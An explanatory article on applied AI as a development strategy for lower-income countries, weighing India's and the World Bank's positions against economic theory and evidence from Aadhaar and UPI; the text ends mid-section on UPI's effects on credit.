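# Deploying AI at population scale as a development strategy for lower-income countries

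## Competing by using AI instead of building frontier models

An applied AI strategy is a national plan to invest in using artificial intelligence (AI) and adapting it to local needs, while leaving others to build the most capable models and chips. In lower-income countries, supporters usually also aim for population-scale deployment, meaning services that reach a large share of a country's people, usually tens of millions, rather than the few thousand a pilot project might reach. Proposed services include crop and weather advice by phone, disease screening in clinics without specialists, tutoring, help for small firms, and faster processing of benefit claims and court cases. Supporters argue that poor countries have too few doctors, teachers and agronomists, that training more takes decades, and that software can supply some of the missing expertise sooner.

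"Lower-income" covers very different countries. The World Bank sorts countries by national income per person into four groups: low income (Ethiopia, Uganda), lower-middle income (India, Kenya, Nigeria), upper-middle income (Brazil, Mexico) and high income. The first three groups, often called developing countries, have 6.8 billion people. Brazil has a sizeable software industry and Uganda has a very small one, so advice that suits one may be of little use to the other.

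### The layers of AI

When a maize farmer in Brazil photographs a diseased plant and sends the picture to a chatbot, she deals only with an application. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), which gives this example, describes the application as the top of five layers. Below it is a model, a program that has learned patterns from examples. Next come the data the model learned from, then the data centres that store the data and run the model, and finally the chips. The chips were probably made to an American design in a Taiwanese factory, using Dutch machinery.

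The lower layers are expensive. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and each machine costs at least $220 million. The hardware in Colossus, the world's most expensive AI supercomputer in June 2025, cost its American owner xAI more than $7 billion. The World Bank expects five American firms (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Only a few developing economies, including Brazil, Mexico and Indonesia, produce more than that in a year. Argentina's GDP was $681 billion in 2025, and Bangladesh's was $458 billion.

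Even with an equal budget, a newcomer would start behind the leading AI firms. A model with more users generates more data, which improves the model and attracts more users. Chip factories become more productive as they produce more. Skilled researchers move to where the leading firms are, and investors follow them, which gives the next generation of researchers a stronger reason to move there too. This applies most strongly to frontier models, the most capable general models available at a given time.

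The lower layers are still partly open. Machines for making the older generations of chips used in cars and household appliances cost between $5 million and $90 million. Malaysia spent decades assembling, testing and packaging chips for others before a local firm, SkyeChip, launched the country's first home-designed advanced AI chip in August 2025. But few low-income countries have even begun this process.

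Using AI has different economics from building it. Once a company has paid to train a model, serving one more customer costs it little. Between late 2022 and late 2024, the price of processing a million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) with a model as capable as the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 to $0.07. Some developers also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt on their own machines.

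Some kinds of AI need only part of the stack. Predictive AI forecasts an outcome or assigns a score, such as the chance of rain or the risk that a borrower will default. A competent team can often build it on a laptop with free software and local data. Generative AI, such as a chatbot, produces text, speech, images or code. It generally needs all five layers, whether a country owns or rents them. The $750 billion barrier is mostly a barrier to building generative AI. The World Bank found that governments in lower-income countries rely overwhelmingly on predictive AI.

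### From a forecast to official advice

The best-known advocate of the strategy is Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of the Indian software company Infosys and the main force behind Aadhaar, India's digital identity system. In 2024 he forecast that India would become the AI "use case capital" of the world. At a launch in Bengaluru, he said India was "not in the arms race to build the next large-language model" (BQ Prime, *Nandan Nilekani Says India To Be AI Use-Case Capital Of World*). He also said frugal AI would have to cost one rupee per transaction, a little over one US cent.

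By August 2026 he had added an explicit economic argument. He told a policy forum in New Delhi that the West was concentrating on larger models, more chips and more data centres, "but infrastructure eventually gets commoditised", according to IANS's *India poised to lead next phase of AI revolution* (2026). A product becomes a commodity when many sellers offer near-identical versions and competition pushes the price towards cost. He argued that profit would then move to applications, where India could win because it had already built digital public infrastructure, the shared identity and payment systems on which other services run. In October he said that AI is not a winner-take-all technology and that nobody can keep it to themselves, according to IANS's *India will lead in how AI is diffused, delivered* (2026).

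India's finance ministry reached a similar position, but with more concern about the country's constraints. Its economists set out this position in early 2026 in *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of the Economic Survey 2025-26. They write that India is short of capital, computing capacity, power and water, that other governments restrict exports of the best processors, and that trying to build frontier models would carry "prohibitive fiscal costs". The ministry prefers that start-ups, universities and public agencies build small models for particular sectors on top of open-weight ones, with the state supplying shared data and computing.

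To support the point about hardware, the economists simulated a group of data-centre operators over ten years. At first the operators queued for loans, but for most of the period the longest queue was for chips. Easier credit shortened the loan queue by two quarters, but operators then joined the chip queue sooner. The economists call the exercise a stress test, not a forecast. The result depends partly on their assumptions that India would account for a small share of world demand and that deliveries would be uncertain. Still, it shows why a government with money to spend might fail to enter the lower layers.

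The ministry disagrees with Nilekani on two points. First, it regards reliance on foreign AI as a strategic danger and concludes that "passive consumption is the riskiest position of all". If India only bought American chatbots in bulk, it would be following Nilekani's slogan but not the ministry's advice. Second, the ministry wants to control the pace of adoption because India has many workers and thin safety nets. It proposes a council that would sort uses of AI into those to deploy now, those to pilot and those to defer.

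Indian policy has always covered more than applications. In January 2025 the government's IndiaAI Mission invited proposals for Indian foundation models, the general models on which others build applications, and it has since supplied chips to a domestic developer. When India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Forbes India's headline was about five new "sovereign" models, meaning models under national control. The government seems to be focusing mainly on applications while supporting some domestic model development as insurance.

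In August 2026, the World Bank made this approach its general advice, summarized as "adopt, adapt, advance". Adopting means using existing tools unchanged. Adapting means fitting AI to local languages, data, laws and devices, and the Bank expects this to bring developing countries the largest gains. Adoption alone is not enough. For example, developers trained a tool in Nigeria on data from high-income countries, and it recommended far more laboratory tests than local medical standards called for. Advancing means building frontier models and the infrastructure behind them, which the Bank considers unrealistic for most developing countries in the near future.

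Much of the adapting would use what the Bank calls small AI, meaning cheap, narrow tools that work with basic phones, weak networks and scarce power. The label covers several designs. One is a compact language model with up to about 10 billion parameters (the internal values that hold what a model has learned), which fits on a phone or laptop and needs no connection, whereas a model with more than 100 billion needs a data centre and a constant link to it. Another is a model for one task, such as Nuru, which diagnoses crop disease from a photograph of a leaf. A third, used by Ask Viamo Anything, lets people reach a large model in the cloud through an ordinary voice call. The caller needs only a phone, but the country still depends on whoever runs the large model.

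Small models can outperform large ones on the specific tasks they are built for. The Bank cites a compact model that detected hate speech on Nigerian Twitter better than a far larger one. Small models do worse on complex or open-ended tasks, and they fail more often in unfamiliar conditions. A screening tool for diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the photographs that nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images.

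The Bank's tone is more urgent than the Indian ministry's. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said at the launch that countries "must hurry" (World Bank, 2026). More than 80 countries had published national AI strategies by mid-2026, but Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries to have done so. A published strategy is weak evidence of activity, since ministries can write one without deploying anything. Even so, the gap suggests that the approach has made the least progress among the governments that most lack expertise.

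### Three claims that travel together

Supporters of the strategy tend to make three claims together. Any one of them could be true for a country while the other two are false, and each needs different evidence.

The most modest claim is that a government with little public money will get more from AI applications than from trying to build frontier models. The cost figures make this hard to dispute, but most low-income countries are not choosing between those two options. Uganda, for example, has to weigh a farming chatbot against nurses, power lines, textbooks or ordinary software. Nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable electricity, and the World Bank itself puts foundations such as electricity first. A fair test of the claim would compare AI services with the best non-AI use of the same funds.

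Another claim is that applications will help poor people. Much of the published support for it consists of large user numbers, which may show only reach. Reach is how many people a service is available to or has enrolled. Use is how many of them turn to it, and how often. An outcome is a change in their lives, such as a bigger harvest, a better test score or an illness caught in time. A service can have enormous reach and no measurable outcome. The Economic Survey's own examples mostly show reach. The ministry reports that AI-enabled farm networks have improved market access and price discovery for 1.8 million farmers in 12 states, but gives no figure for their incomes. A classroom-monitoring pilot in the city of Pimpri-Chinchwad covered 18 classrooms, and the reported gains were in student engagement and teachers' focus, not test scores.

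Outcomes are harder to establish because people who take up a new tool often differ from those who do not. A farmer who downloads an advice app may already be richer or more ambitious than her neighbour. Researchers deal with this by running a randomised trial, in which they decide by lottery who gets the tool. The two groups are then alike on average at the start, so a later difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the tool.

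To compare trials that used different tests, researchers often report an effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and a programme raises the average by 3, the effect size is 3 ÷ 15, or 0.2 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a pupil from the middle of the class to above about 58 percent of it. An effect size doesn't measure cost or show whether a programme that worked in 40 schools would work in 40,000. Pilots have multiplied, but the World Bank says definitive evidence that AI improves services at scale is "hard to find".

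The boldest claim is that applications will give a country a lasting competitive advantage. This is hard to reconcile with Nilekani's forecast that models and computing will become commodities. If they become cheap for India, they also become cheap for Indonesia, Brazil and California, and rivals can copy a use case that works. For the advantage to last, a country would need something its rivals cannot easily buy, perhaps its data, its command of local languages or its existing payment systems. If the forecast is wrong, the owners of the scarce layers could raise their prices and take most of the profit. The evidence on the forecast is mixed. Prices have fallen steeply, but developers now release a smaller share of notable models openly than they did in 2020.

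The finance ministry's claim that India's *comparative* advantage lies in applications is easier to defend. In economics, this means only that India gives up less by specialising in applications than it would in other fields, which can be true even of a country that doesn't lead the world in anything.

### The charge of hype

The fullest criticism of the idea came from Mila Samdub, a researcher on digital infrastructure and a visiting fellow at Yale Law School. In *India as the 'AI Use Case Capital of the World'*, Samdub (2025) describes the talk of use cases as a kind of hype, meaning an inflated promise that still has real effects. The essay's main concern is who gains from the promise. In Samdub's account, the government gets an image of modern benevolence, and India gets a claim to speak for poorer countries. Philanthropic funders get a new programme, Indian software firms get data and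 test subjects, and American technology companies get a respectable reason to expand.

Samdub backs this with evidence on what had appeared by May 2025. Applications in farming, health and schooling were largely speculative. Microsoft and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras had launched Jugalbandi, a chatbot that explains government services in local languages, amid wide publicity in 2023. It had no published usage figures, and its website was offline. A 2024 survey of more than 120 Indian generative AI start-ups found that 70 percent served only business clients, and farming was not among their five main sectors. Samdub thinks this makes commercial sense because the poor have little to spend; one venture capital report called the poorest billion Indians "unmonetizable". A few foreign firms still controlled the chips, the cloud and the models. Samdub also argues that the underlying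 problems call for structural reform and mass employment, which chatbots will not bring.

Supporters can partly answer the criticism about testing, because researchers have now run randomised trials of several of these tools, some with encouraging results. "Speculative" therefore no longer describes the whole field. Jugalbandi remains a warning about launches that nobody follows up.

The World Bank in effect accepts Samdub's facts about the start-ups but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that because poor users cannot pay what a service is worth to them, private firms will supply too little of it, so governments should fund it, open their data and write procurement rules that favour tools suited to local conditions. This is a sound argument for public spending, but it weakens the larger vision, because a service that depends on public money looks more like a welfare programme than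 an export industry. It may help the poor a good deal but do little for the country's position in the world AI market.

Samdub and the finance ministry largely agree that dependence is a problem, and they differ mainly over how to solve it. The ministry relies on open-weight models run on local hardware. Samdub wants the people who are now users and data sources to become owners and producers of AI, but concedes that real alternatives are largely speculative.

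The reply on jobs is the weakest. *India Will Become A Leader In Applied AI* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that Nilekani expects large companies to cut more jobs than they add and small ones to do the hiring. He has spoken of "a million companies employing one person each". He put the number of Indian start-ups at around 150,000 and said that growth of about 20 percent a year could take it past one million by 2035. At that rate it would reach roughly 775,000; reaching a million would take growth of more than 23 percent a year for nine years. Even a million one-person firms would employ only a small share of a labour force of several hundred million.

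## What economic theory predicts for countries that adopt a technology late

The applied AI strategy assumes that a country can gain a great deal from a technology it did not invent. Economists and historians have examined this idea by studying steam power, electricity and computers, which they call general-purpose technologies. Such a technology keeps improving, is used in most industries and leads to new inventions in the industries that adopt it. The World Bank also classes AI as a general-purpose technology, so the earlier cases are a reasonable guide to what late adopters can expect.

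### Spreading a technology instead of inventing it

Indian supporters of the strategy often cite Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding argues that the country that leads the world economy after an industrial revolution is the one where ordinary firms across the economy learn to use the new technology fastest. The usual explanation, based on leading sectors, is that a country takes the lead by dominating a fast-growing new industry and earning near-monopoly profits. Ding argues that the gain from widespread use is larger, though it comes later.

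*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, discusses his historical cases. Britain led the first industrial revolution because mechanisation spread across many industries, helped by evening lectures at mechanics' institutes. In the late nineteenth century Germany had celebrated chemists, but the United States spread machine tools, interchangeable parts and basic chemical processes more widely, and its productivity pulled ahead. In the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, but computers spread further through the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s. Ding gives much of the credit to what he calls skill infrastructure, meaning schools and training that produce many competent engineers as well as a few brilliant ones.

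Maruwada and Chitkara (2025), in *AI adoption at scale is hard*, apply this argument to India. Shankar Maruwada runs the EkStep Foundation, which Nilekani co-founded. They also argue that people take up a technology more readily when an institution sets the standards and answers for mistakes, because users then don't have to judge the tool's reliability themselves. The article is advocacy and does not test whether Ding's theory holds for a country at India's income level.

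That is doubtful, because Ding was studying great powers. In his reply he confirms that every country in his historical cases was among the top six economic powers of its time. Britain, the United States and the rivals they beat could all build the new machines as well as use them. The cases therefore suggest that wide use matters more than dominating one industry among countries capable of both, but they can't show that a country can prosper if it leaves others to build the technology. The book also has a statistical chapter on software training and computerisation in a broader range of countries. The idea that more engineers help a technology spread probably applies to poor countries better than the idea that diffusion brings economic leadership.

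With so few cases, other explanations are also possible. David Kang, one of the reviewers, thinks Japan fell short because it had far fewer people than the United States and put off economic reform. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real because its output per person reached about 85 percent of the American level in the early 1990s. This answers Kang's point about population better than his point about reform.

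Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether dependence on foreign platforms could create bottlenecks that a theory about domestic institutions would miss. This objection matters more for lower-income countries. Unlike nineteenth-century America, which could make its own machine tools, a country that rents foreign models could lose access to them. Ding does not address this objection in his reply to Drezner and colleagues.

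Ding concedes that promoting diffusion is politically difficult because its benefits go to many people in small amounts, while a policy of backing one industry has a small group of winners to lobby for it. This may partly explain why India promotes applications but also pays for national models.

### Early arrival, light use

Poor countries have done much better at acquiring new technologies than at using them intensively. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) measures these two aspects of diffusion separately. The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. The intensity of use is how much of the technology the country ends up using, after adjusting for richer economies' greater demand for everything.

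The economists traced 25 technologies, from spinning spindles to the internet, across 139 countries and two centuries. When they plotted use against time, the curves had much the same shape across countries. A late start moves a country's curve to the right, and light use moves it down, so the economists could estimate the two effects separately.

Adoption lags have shrunk. The average lag was 130 years for spindles, 47 for electricity and 6 for the internet, and lags fell faster outside the West than within it. The World Bank uses a different measure, the time from when high-income countries began using a technology to when lower-income countries used it widely. That lag also fell, from about 80 years for steam to about 40 for electricity and about 20 for computers and the internet.

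But the gap between how intensively Western and non-Western countries use a technology has been wider for newer technologies. Comin and Mestieri estimate that average use outside the West is 47 percent of the Western level. On their trend line, non-Western use relative to the West would be about 40 percent lower for a technology invented in 1950 than for one invented in 1850.

Countries that adopt a technology at the same time can still diverge in income if more workers use it in one than in the other. Suppose countries A and B have the same income and adopt the same tool in the same year. The tool raises a worker's output by 20 percent. In A, 60 percent of workers use it, so national output rises by 12 percent (0.6 × 20). In B, 15 percent use it, and output rises by 3 percent. A is now about 9 percent richer than B (1.12 ÷ 1.03 = 1.087). If the same thing happens with five technologies in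 turn, A ends up 52 percent richer (1.087⁵ ≈ 1.52). If B had instead adopted the tool ten years late but then reached 60 percent, the gap from that tool would have closed.

Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the level elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri estimated trends in how long countries took to adopt new technologies and how intensively they used them. When they put these trends into a growth model, it reproduced 75 percent of the increase in the income gap. Longer adoption lags outside the West explained much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explained it in the twentieth.

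This is a strong reason not to treat AI's rapid arrival as a sign that poor countries are catching up. But the 75 percent figure comes from a model, and "intensity" covers every obstacle specific to a country and a technology. Low intensity could reflect bad roads, scarce credit or an interest group that blocks a competitor, and the economists do not try to identify which. The trend is also of little use for predicting how any single technology will spread, since the date of invention explains only about 11 percent of the variation in intensity outside the West. Across all the countries studied, average use of mobile phones and personal computers was about half the Western level, compared with about a quarter for cars and mechanical harvesters. AI on cheap phones might also be used more intensively than the trend predicts.

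In *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence*, Comin (2014) conjectures that late adopters lack know-how, because firms find profitable uses for a new technology by drawing on their experience with an earlier one. He therefore thinks people exaggerate the potential for leapfrogging, in which a country skips a stage, as many did by going straight to mobile phones without landlines. If he is right, a shop with digital sales records will find more uses for AI than one that keeps its accounts in a notebook.

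Early evidence on AI is consistent with this. By April 2025, nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 0.7 percent in low-income ones, according to the World Bank. Even after researchers allowed for income, people used chatbots more intensively in countries with better electricity and internet, more schooling and more effective government.

Getting AI a year sooner is worth little by itself when adoption lags are already short. It is worth more if, as Comin believes, early use teaches people skills they will need for later tools.

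### Why the payoff is slow

Even heavy use of a new technology may not raise output for years. The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known example in a 1990 article on the dynamo. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to each machine. At first many owners replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put them in lighter, single-storey buildings. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

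Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a general version of this pattern in 2021 and called it the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a new technology spends time on training, new procedures and better data. Official statistics count the workers' time but mostly leave out the value of what they build.

Suppose ten workers make 100 units a year, and the firm moves two of them to reorganising the business. Output falls to 80, so measured productivity drops from 10 units per worker to 8. Two years later the new system lets all ten workers make 130 units, and productivity rises to 13. On a graph, this dip and climb looks roughly like a J. The three economists estimated that counting the hidden investment that accompanied American computers and software would put productivity in 2017 about 16 percent above the official figure.

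The dip is partly an accounting effect, but the firm still has 20 fewer units to sell. A large company in a rich country can borrow to cover the loss until productivity rises, but a small workshop in Dhaka may be unable to borrow at all, in which case it will never reach the upward part of the J-curve.

Public agencies have a similar problem. *AI Adoption Journey for Population Scale* (Kapoor and Lall, 2026) describes a typical department that pilots an AI assistant for citizens' requests. A month later, staff are still following the old process alongside the new one, supervisors are nervous about who is accountable, and the department bears the cost of two systems. Kapoor and Lall, who work for EkStep and its AI initiative, propose building common components once, including data permissions, speech recognition, safety checks and staff training, and reusing them for every service. This could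 make the dip shallower for later services, although they give no figures for the savings.

AI might also shorten the delay by helping with the reorganisation, since coding assistants let people with little programming experience build software. But removing one bottleneck often exposes another. The World Bank's example is a drug company that uses AI to discover medicines but lacks the capacity to test them in human trials.

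### Tools made for other people's skills

Daron Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti proposed a different reason for low returns in a 2001 article, *Productivity Differences*. Inventors design for paying customers, most of whom are in rich countries with many skilled workers. When a poor country imports the technology, less-trained workers have to do jobs designed for trained ones and get less out of it. A productivity gap therefore remains even if every country has access to the same technology. Economists call this inappropriate technology. AI adds another source of mismatch because the data it learns from may describe other countries' patients, crops or laws.

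Supporters of the strategy reasonably reply that AI can supply skill as well as require it. According to the World Bank, AI may take over the most expert parts of a job, so that people need fewer qualifications to do it. It may also let nurses screen medical images that only specialists could read before, or save time for people already doing the work, such as teachers planning lessons. If AI does replace scarce expertise, the countries with the fewest experts could gain the most, which is the opposite of what Acemoglu and Zilibotti's theory implies.

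Suppose that out of 100 people with a hypothetical disease, a specialist would detect 90, a nurse with an AI tool 80, and a nurse alone 50. A hospital that replaced its specialist with a nurse and the tool would detect 10 fewer cases, though it might save money. A clinic that has only a nurse would detect 30 more cases by adding the tool, but if the local health system can treat only 40 percent of those patients, 12 benefit. Districts that are short of experts therefore have more to gain from the tool, but they are often short of medicines too, which reduces the gain.

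The evidence that AI helps less experienced workers catch up is also narrower than the argument it is used to support. The World Bank cites studies of customer support, professional writing and software development, where people work on computers and already know something about the task. A village health worker who cannot tell a good answer from a dangerous one is less able to benefit from AI.

Which theory applies probably depends on the tool. A voice service that gives a farmer one clear recommendation requires little of its user, but a data-analysis assistant needs clean records and someone who can spot a wrong result. That makes the assistant much more like the imported machines Acemoglu and Zilibotti wrote about.

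### Who keeps the profit

Useful applications may not make money for the country that develops them. Nilekani's forecast that profit will move to applications does rest on the sound economic principle that profit goes to whoever sells the part buyers can't easily get elsewhere.

Suppose a year of farming advice by phone is worth $10 to a farmer. Running the model costs its owner $2, and running the application costs another firm $1. The service is worth $7 more than it costs to run, and competition determines who gets that $7.

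| Market | Farmer pays | Model owner's profit | Application firm's profit | Farmer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, one application | $10 | $0 | $7 | $0 |
| One model, many applications | $10 | $7 | $0 | $0 |
| Many models, many applications | $3 | $0 | $0 | $7 |

When there is only one model, its owner can charge application firms $9, which leaves them just enough to cover their own costs. (A real monopolist would have to leave the farmer some gain as a reason to sign up.)

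Nilekani's forecast holds only in the situation in the top row, where models are cheap and applications are hard to copy. If a firm in Pune builds a crop adviser that rivals can match, competition drives the price towards $3, unless a government contract or a brand that farmers trust protects the firm. Model developers can also sell applications themselves, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. If models become cheap while advanced chips stay scarce, the profit will go to the chip makers.

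The outcome in the bottom row is bad for the Pune firm's shareholders and excellent for farmers. A government that mainly wants to help poor people should aim for it. Kapoor and Lall propose shared components that would push the market toward that outcome by making applications cheaper to build, and they want the approach to work worldwide. The country would still gain from more productive farms, but so would any other country that used the same tools. A government that wants a lasting lead in selling applications abroad would have reason to keep some of those components to itself.

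### What building models teaches

Critics of the strategy can also appeal to the theory of learning by doing, which the economist Kenneth Arrow set out in 1962. Producers become more efficient as they gain experience, and other firms can benefit from what they learn. A team that trains its own model, even a mediocre one, learns how to prepare data, find out why the model fails in Hausa or Odia, and check a supplier's claims. It would learn much less about how models work by only buying access to a finished one. On this view, a national model that loses money could still be worth funding for the skills its team gains. Malaysia's progress from packaging chips for others to designing one offers some support, although it took decades.

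Comin supports only part of this argument. In his account, people acquire know-how by using technologies at work and studying them at school. Countries that were ahead in a sector around 1500 later set up schools to teach its skills, which helped them adopt newer technologies in the same sector. Comin's account and Ding's emphasis on a broad base of engineers both support training many people to apply AI over paying for one elite team, whose members might leave for better-paid jobs abroad. Adapting open-weight models is a sensible compromise, because it gives engineers some experience of how models work without the cost of building a frontier one.

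However, using AI does not guarantee learning. The World Bank warns that AI may reduce demand for entry-level workers in fields such as software services, and so reduce their chances to learn on the job. A country could then use AI heavily while training fewer of the people it needs to adapt the next generation of tools.

### When the theory favours the strategy

According to the theory, some uses of AI suit late adopters much better than others. A monsoon forecast delivered by voice call is close to ideal. Few farmers have a meteorologist to consult, many already own a phone, and they can act on the forecast by changing when they plant. The forecaster needs good local weather data, but no office has to reorganise first. An assistant for processing benefit claims is harder to deploy because it needs usable records, new procedures and a budget for the period when staff run the old and new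 systems together. Even an accurate diagnostic tool will do little for patients in a district without medicines.

Under a national strategy, the government also needs to train enough engineers to adapt tools for local use, and it needs several suppliers or an open-weight alternative so that no single model owner can take most of the value. Where poor electricity or schooling keeps use low, spending to improve them may raise output more than spending on AI, and would also make later AI tools more useful.

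This alone would not give a country a lasting advantage over others. India's most plausible source of such an advantage is its digital identity and payment systems.

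## What digital identity and payment systems achieved, and how far AI resembles them

India enrolled more than a billion people in a digital identity scheme in under six years, and its instant payment system now handles hundreds of millions of payments a day. Supporters of the applied AI strategy often cite this record as evidence that India can spread AI in the same way. Whether the record supports that claim depends on what the two systems changed in people's lives and whether AI shares the features that let them grow.

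### What happens in an identity check and a payment

The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), a government agency, runs Aadhaar. When someone enrols, the agency records their name, date of birth, sex, address and photograph, takes ten fingerprints and scans of both irises, and gives them a 12-digit number.

Suppose she later goes to collect subsidised rice. The shopkeeper enters her details on a handheld device, and she presses a finger on its scanner. The device encrypts the print and sends it through a licensed intermediary to the UIDAI, whose computers compare it only with the print on file for her number, which is faster and more reliable than searching a billion records for a match. The shop receives a yes or a no. Aadhaar confirms only that she is the person who enrolled, and the food department's records determine how much rice she can have.

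The Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which began in 2016, moves money between accounts at different banks. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a non-profit company that banks own, runs the switch at its centre. If a customer of bank A pays 120 rupees to a vegetable seller who uses bank B, the steps are:

1. The customer scans the seller's printed code with a payment app, which reads his payment address. She types in 120 and her secret PIN.
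2. The app encrypts the PIN and sends the request to the NPCI switch through a partner bank.
3. The switch looks up which account lies behind the seller's address.
4. The switch asks bank A for the money. Bank A checks the PIN and the balance, then deducts 120 rupees.
5. The switch tells bank B to add 120 rupees to the seller's account, and both people see the result within seconds.

The banks later add up what they owe one another and settle the difference through their accounts at the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank.

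Banks and app companies can build on UPI because they all follow one set of rules for formatting a request, addressing an account and reporting a failure. Connecting 100 banks directly to one another would take 4,950 links, while connecting each of them to a common switch takes 100. A start-up with a new app can reach customers of every bank, and a customer can change apps without changing banks. The World Bank credits this openness with preventing the lock-in that payment platforms often create elsewhere.

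UPI is open to competing apps, but Google Pay and Walmart-backed PhonePe together handled 80 percent of its payments in November 2025, according to Entrackr's *PhonePe gains market share in November, Google Pay sees marginal dip*. In 2020, NPCI announced a 30 percent cap on any one app's share, then repeatedly postponed it. Still, a customer who leaves PhonePe keeps her bank account and can pay the same people, which limits how badly a dominant company can treat her.

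UPI carried 24.72 billion payments in November 2026 (about 824 million a day), according to IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026). This was roughly twice the monthly total three years earlier. Most payments are small. In the first half of 2026, UPI accounted for 86.7 percent of India's payments by number but only 9.6 percent by value, with an average payment of 1,297 rupees, according to central bank data reported in Prokerala's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026). Aadhaar handles about 100 million identity checks a day for more than 600 organisations, and the UIDAI is preparing for up to 300 million, according to Prokerala's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026).

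Other countries have chosen different designs. Brazil's central bank writes the rules for Pix, the country's instant payment system, and operates it. When Pix opened in 2020, the central bank required large banks to join, so customers could pay almost anyone from the start. Estonia's X-Road, in use since 2001, moves records between agencies that each keep their own database. A benefits office that needs to confirm a birth sends a signed, encrypted request straight to the population register, so Estonia doesn't need one central store of everyone's data.

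### Welfare payments in Andhra Pradesh

The strongest evidence that such systems help poor people comes from the southern Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. In *Building State Capacity*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016) describe how they and the state government randomised the order in which 157 subdistricts, home to 19 million people, received biometric smartcards. The cards served two programmes, one that guarantees every rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year and another that pays pensions to poor people who cannot work. With the cards, local bank staff checked recipients' identity biometrically and paid them cash in their own village.

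Workers on the jobs scheme spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment and received it six to ten days sooner. Their households' earnings from the scheme rose by 24 percent, although the government spent no more on it. The extra money came from a fall in leakage, the funds that leave the treasury but never reach the intended recipient. Leakage fell by 12.7 percentage points, or about two-fifths.

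Access to the scheme did not fall, and the share of households that reported working on it rose by 7 percentage points, from 42 percent. The economists traced the increase to fingerprint checks making one kind of fraud harder, in which officials claimed wages in the name of someone who had received neither work nor pay. Once workers had to give a fingerprint to be paid, officials apparently found it easier to provide real work than to claim wages this way.

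After two years, only about half of payments in the treated subdistricts used the new system. The economists compared whole subdistricts, including places the rollout had missed, so the results show what a government can expect from an incomplete launch. Even so, they valued the time saved by workers on the jobs scheme at $4.5 million, against a cost of $4 million. They also estimated that leakage fell by $38.5 million a year, though this was mostly a transfer from corrupt officials to workers.

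The new system changed both who delivered the money and how recipients proved their identity. Payments arrived faster in villages that had switched to the new staff, whether or not a recipient had a card, but leakage fell only among people who had cards. Muralidharan and colleagues did not randomise this part of the comparison, but it suggests that reorganisation reduced the delays and biometrics reduced the fraud. A government that bought the scanners but kept the old payment chain would probably have reduced fraud but not delays.

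This trial did not test Aadhaar, although advocates sometimes cite it as evidence for the system. Tech Policy Press' *Aadhaar's Success Story Deserves a Closer Look* points out that the smartcards ran on a separate state database and that the programme began in 2006, three years before Aadhaar existed. Andhra Pradesh had more administrative capacity than many Indian states and put a great deal of political effort into the project, so others may struggle to copy it, as VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* warns.

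### Food rations in Jharkhand

The same three economists later studied Aadhaar itself in Jharkhand, a poorer state in eastern India, and the results were much worse. The state had begun requiring a fingerprint check at shops selling subsidised food. The researchers randomised when the requirement reached different subdistricts, in an experiment covering about 15 million beneficiaries.

Requiring a fingerprint did not reduce leakage by itself. The fingerprint shows that a customer came to the shop, but a dealer can still record five kilograms of rice and hand over four. Households that had not already linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10 percent less than before.

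In 2017 the state went further and used the electronic sales records to work out how much grain each shop should still have in stock, then reduced the shop's next delivery by that amount. Leakage fell sharply, but people also received less food. Many dealers no longer had the grain that the records implied, and passed part of the shortfall on to customers. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) estimates that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms. The evidence on this second stage is weaker than the evidence on the first because it comes from a natural experiment, in which researchers study the effects of a change they did not control.

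The state could have avoided some of this harm by letting dealers start with a clean stock record. It could then have tightened control over future deliveries without reducing what customers received because of past theft. Andhra Pradesh's rules were also more lenient, since people in converted villages could collect their money without a smartcard.

In March 2017 Jharkhand's top civil servant said the state government would cancel every ration card that wasn't linked to Aadhaar, The Wire reports. The state food minister confirmed that one family, in which a member died, had lost its card for this reason. Officials usually defend such orders as a way to remove "ghosts", fictitious people in whose names somebody else collects benefits.

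This also makes the government's claims about savings hard to interpret. Suppose a state cancels 100 cards, 60 of them fraudulent and 40 belonging to families who had trouble with the paperwork. If it counts all 100 as fraud prevented, it overstates the savings from stopping fraud by two-thirds and records the harm to 40 families as a success. According to Tech Policy Press, no independent study has cleanly separated the two groups in the national figures.

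### Effects on credit and income

Nobody has randomised access to UPI across a country, so economists have used accidental differences in when places gained access. Some banks joined UPI within months of its launch and others took longer, which gave a head start to districts where the early banks already had many depositors. If those districts then grew faster than others, and had not done so before, UPI is a plausible cause.

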